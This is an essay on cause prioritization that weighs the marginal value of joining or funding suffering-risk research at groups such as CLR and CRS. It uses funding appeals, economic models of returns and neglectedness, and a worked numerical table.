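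S-risk research has already done some of its set-up work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its 2022 appeal that it grew out of a Swiss student group that began in 2011, that it coined the term "risks of astronomical suffering" in 2016 and that it ran its first series of research workshops in 2019. Someone who joins the field now finds an existing vocabulary, colleagues and paid jobs. Newer topics within the field are at an earlier stage. CLR published its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements only in April 2026, and a person hired to work on it may spend the first year much as saulius describes.

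Donors can also worry that a small gift will achieve nothing if a funding threshold isn't met. Under the 2022 appeal, one reader asked whether a $1,000 donation would be wasted if CLR missed its fundraising goals. CLR answered that this could happen only if it became insolvent in the short term, which was very unlikely, and that a smaller shortfall would just mean downsizing sooner. Hiring is less gradual, because an organization can't add a fraction of a post for each small donation. But if a post costs $100,000 and a donor doesn't know how close the total is, $1,000 has roughly a 1% chance of determining whether the post is funded, so its expected value is about the same as if posts were divisible.

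### How common increasing returns are

Economists have reason to expect diminishing returns in competitive markets, because a firm that could produce more cheaply by growing would grow and undercut its rivals until the advantage ran out. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that this mechanism is weak among charities, because donors seldom notice that a cause would become more cost-effective with more money. A small research field could therefore continue to have increasing returns for years.

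A commenter replied that research shows diminishing returns in practice, citing evidence that scientific fields need more and more researchers to keep progress going. The post's author answered that this evidence concerns percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but a doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds tens of thousands of times more than before. The right measure depends on what people value, which for s-risks is presumably the absolute reduction in expected suffering. There is no data on how that reduction has changed as the field grew.

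In another Forum essay, Donny Feng uses solar power to show that a crowded field may still have rising returns. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More deployment makes panels cheaper and encourages others to build storage and grids. Feng expects diminishing returns mainly where interventions are independent of each other, as with bed nets. Research on s-risks lies between solar power and bed nets, because a paper can give the next researcher a better question but doesn't lower production costs the way a factory does.

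### Substitutes and complements

Adding AI safety, animal advocacy and peace research to the 14 FTE lowered the value of another specialist because the formula counted work in those fields as a *substitute*, which uses up opportunities the specialist would have taken. Work in a neighbouring field can also be a *complement*, which makes the specialist more productive, and the same field may be both a substitute and a complement.

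Researchers most clearly substitute for each other when two groups are likely to make the same discovery, as happened with inoculation prompting. They can also complement each other. The CLR Fund's managers hoped the project funded by the University of Michigan grant would produce training environments and ready-made algorithms that other researchers could use. If it did, each additional bargaining researcher at CLR would achieve more because of the Michigan researchers' work.

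A neighbouring field can also supply an audience. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wants AI companies to adopt its proposals on safe Pareto improvements, which is unlikely to happen unless someone inside those companies understands them. According to CLR's mid-2026 update, people from outside CLR criticised drafts of the proposals and suggested others at a workshop in February 2026. CLR also wanted its new community coordinator to focus on people with connections to AI laboratories. For this kind of work, a larger AI safety field probably makes a specialist more valuable.

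The loss from overlapping work and the gain from better tools multiply. Suppose company teams would do 60% of what a new persona researcher at CLR could do, but their tools make the researcher twice as productive on the remaining 40%. The researcher is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of what they would be worth alone, a discount of 20%. If the tools tripled productivity, the figure would be 1.2, so the company teams' work would make the researcher more valuable. The fivefold discount for AI safety at a 5% weight assumes no such help.

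Advocacy raises a similar issue. *Neglectedness is overrated*, also from the Forum, argues that political and moral progress often works by "crowding in": each extra protester makes a demonstration more powerful, and each supporter makes a cause harder for politicians to ignore. This could apply to CRS, which tries to persuade people to give more weight to suffering, but only if the supporters want the same thing. Ten thousand people campaigning for hens may do very little to help someone who asks a parliament to regulate simulated minds.

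### What is scarce

Even a neglected field may be unable to use more of what a particular newcomer offers. The evidence on whether s-risk work lacks money or people changes over time, and the same document often contains evidence for both.

In September 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund had more money than suitable projects to spend it on. Its managers supported Wild Animal Initiative partly because they had plenty of money. In the same round, four people asked for $75,000 to model cooperation in technological races. Advisers liked the general direction, but one doubted that the modelling method suited AI races, and another thought the team might need more research experience. The managers gave $20,000, mostly as an investment in the applicants' careers.

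By December 2022 CLR was short of money, and it set three goals in its fundraising appeal. Raising $750,000 would give it nine months of reserves, and $2.17 million would give it a year of reserves and let it undo some of its cuts. Only the highest goal, $3.18 million, included a small increase in staff. Money was the urgent problem, but CLR also said in the appeal that "limited staff capacity" had kept it from running community projects it had wanted to run.

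The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) got through the emergency. Its *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) is marked as successfully completed, with 19 supporters, and CLR finished 2023 with a surplus. In its latest appeal, for $400,000 in December 2025, CLR wanted the money chiefly to add people rather than to keep those it had. Its summer fellowship had received a record number of applications that year but took only four fellows. This suggests that CLR had enough interested people but lacked experienced ones, who take years to train and whom it had been losing.

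CLR's 2026 update fits this reading. CLR describes its work on safe Pareto improvements as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity", and responded with a course to train more people. A reply to a reader under an earlier update called both talent and funding important constraints. It added that donating around $100,000 a year could be very impactful, but that people well suited to direct work still had a strong case for doing it.

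The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is easier to expand with money alone. In its plans for 2024, it described its funding as relatively stable, with about nine months of expenses in reserve. Two years later it had a funding gap and a larger team, many of whom worked part-time. It could presumably pay people it already knows and trusts to work more hours. But CRS (2025) warned that it might not spend donations beyond that gap until later.

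Money may become even less scarce. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. None of this money has to go to s-risks, but a general increase in funding for AI safety could easily reach the Center on Long-term Risk (CLR). Macroscopic, which already funds CLR, bought Anthropic shares early, and CLR also lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors.

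Doubling a field's money lowers its neglectedness score by 0.6 points on the 80,000 Hours rubric. That would mislead someone deciding whether to become an s-risk researcher, because more money doesn't necessarily make another researcher less valuable. Suppose effective resources equal the square root of the product of money and people, so that each is of limited use without the other. If the good done is proportional to effective resources, doubling the money raises the value of one more researcher by 41%. If the good done grows only with the logarithm of effective resources, doubling the money leaves that value unchanged, although it halves the value of the next dollar.

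### What the small size of the field reveals

Few people may work on a problem because they have overlooked it, or because they have looked and found little worth doing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* puts this into a model. The good that a cause achieves is

(P + u) × ln r,

where r is the resources that others put in, P is the importance and tractability you can see, and u is the part you can't. One more unit of resources then adds (P + u)/r. If other people choose causes for reasons unrelated to u, the best estimate is P/r, and neglectedness matters exactly as much as the basic framework implies. If they share some of your values and know something about u, they will tend to join causes where u is high. A small field is then likely to have a low u, which offsets part of the gain from dividing by a smaller r.

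Suppose two problems look equally good to you, with P = 100, but 20 people work on A and 180 on B.

| What the other workers know | True merit of A and B | Value of the next person on A | Value of the next person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing you don't know | 100 and 100 | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| Something | 60 and 140 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Everything, and they share your values | 20 and 180 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

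In the last row, people have moved between the problems until neither is a better choice, so the headcount doesn't help you choose between them. The rule can fail even though the model favors it by assuming that returns diminish and that your work doesn't change how much others do.

The last row describes s-risks poorly. Most of the world's donors and researchers have never considered the subject, so we can infer almost nothing about u from their absence. A low share price is informative because many investors have studied the company, whereas only a few hundred people have examined s-risks.

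The judgments of those few hundred people still matter, however. 80,000 Hours has examined s-risks and ranks other problems above them. Most of CLR's former summer fellows now work elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in CLR's 2022 appeal that he had left for OpenAI because his work was mostly AI forecasting, which benefits from being done inside a lab. He still considered s-risk reduction a high priority. Others may have left because CLR had no post for them. The departures are therefore only weak evidence against the work, though stronger than the indifference of people who have never heard of it.

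The post recommends looking for causes that are neglected because other people's values differ from yours. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) gives the reasoning. If you value an outcome K times as much as society does, then all else equal, working towards it should be K times as effective by your standards as other investments. This is because society stops investing in the outcome when another dollar spent there is worth no more to it than a dollar spent elsewhere, and you value what that dollar buys K times as much. Someone who gives suffering five times the usual weight therefore gets a factor of five without counting how many people work on reducing it.

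CLR's 2022 appeal gives three possible reasons to support s-risk work. One is a combination of suffering-focused ethics and concern for the far future, which is a difference in values of this kind. Another is the belief that the future isn't good enough in expectation to make preventing extinction the priority. That belief is partly a factual judgement, and well-informed people who disagree with it may know something that its supporters don't. The third is that s-risks are comparatively neglected, which can't justify the work by itself because it doesn't explain why others neglect them.

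Low probability is one explanation for the field's small size, and it directly affects the work's value. A donor who thinks an s-risk is a hundred times less likely than extinction may have had good reason not to fund work on it, and the estimate of scale should already reflect that low probability. Counting the donor's absence as a further advantage would make the cause look better because it is improbable.

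Doubts about tractability are harder to dismiss, since even sympathetic observers have them. Feng notes that low funding can reflect a lack of promising, scalable projects. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in a testimonial for CLR's 2022 appeal that he was glad somebody was doing its job. He could recognise only occasional, small progress in CLR's work, and he thought it had spent effort on obvious dead ends, but he found any progress in such a difficult area laudable. On that view, the field's difficulty cancels some of the benefit of its being neglected.

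The s-risk field is small partly because it holds back its own growth. CLR says it is careful in how it communicates about s-risks and that this limits its outreach, and in 2022 it expected its community to keep growing slowly without broader publicity. The field can therefore stay small even if many people would find the work worthwhile. But CLR is cautious because it thinks careless work on s-risks could do harm, and if it is right, a newcomer with poor judgement could do more harm than good in a field of any size.
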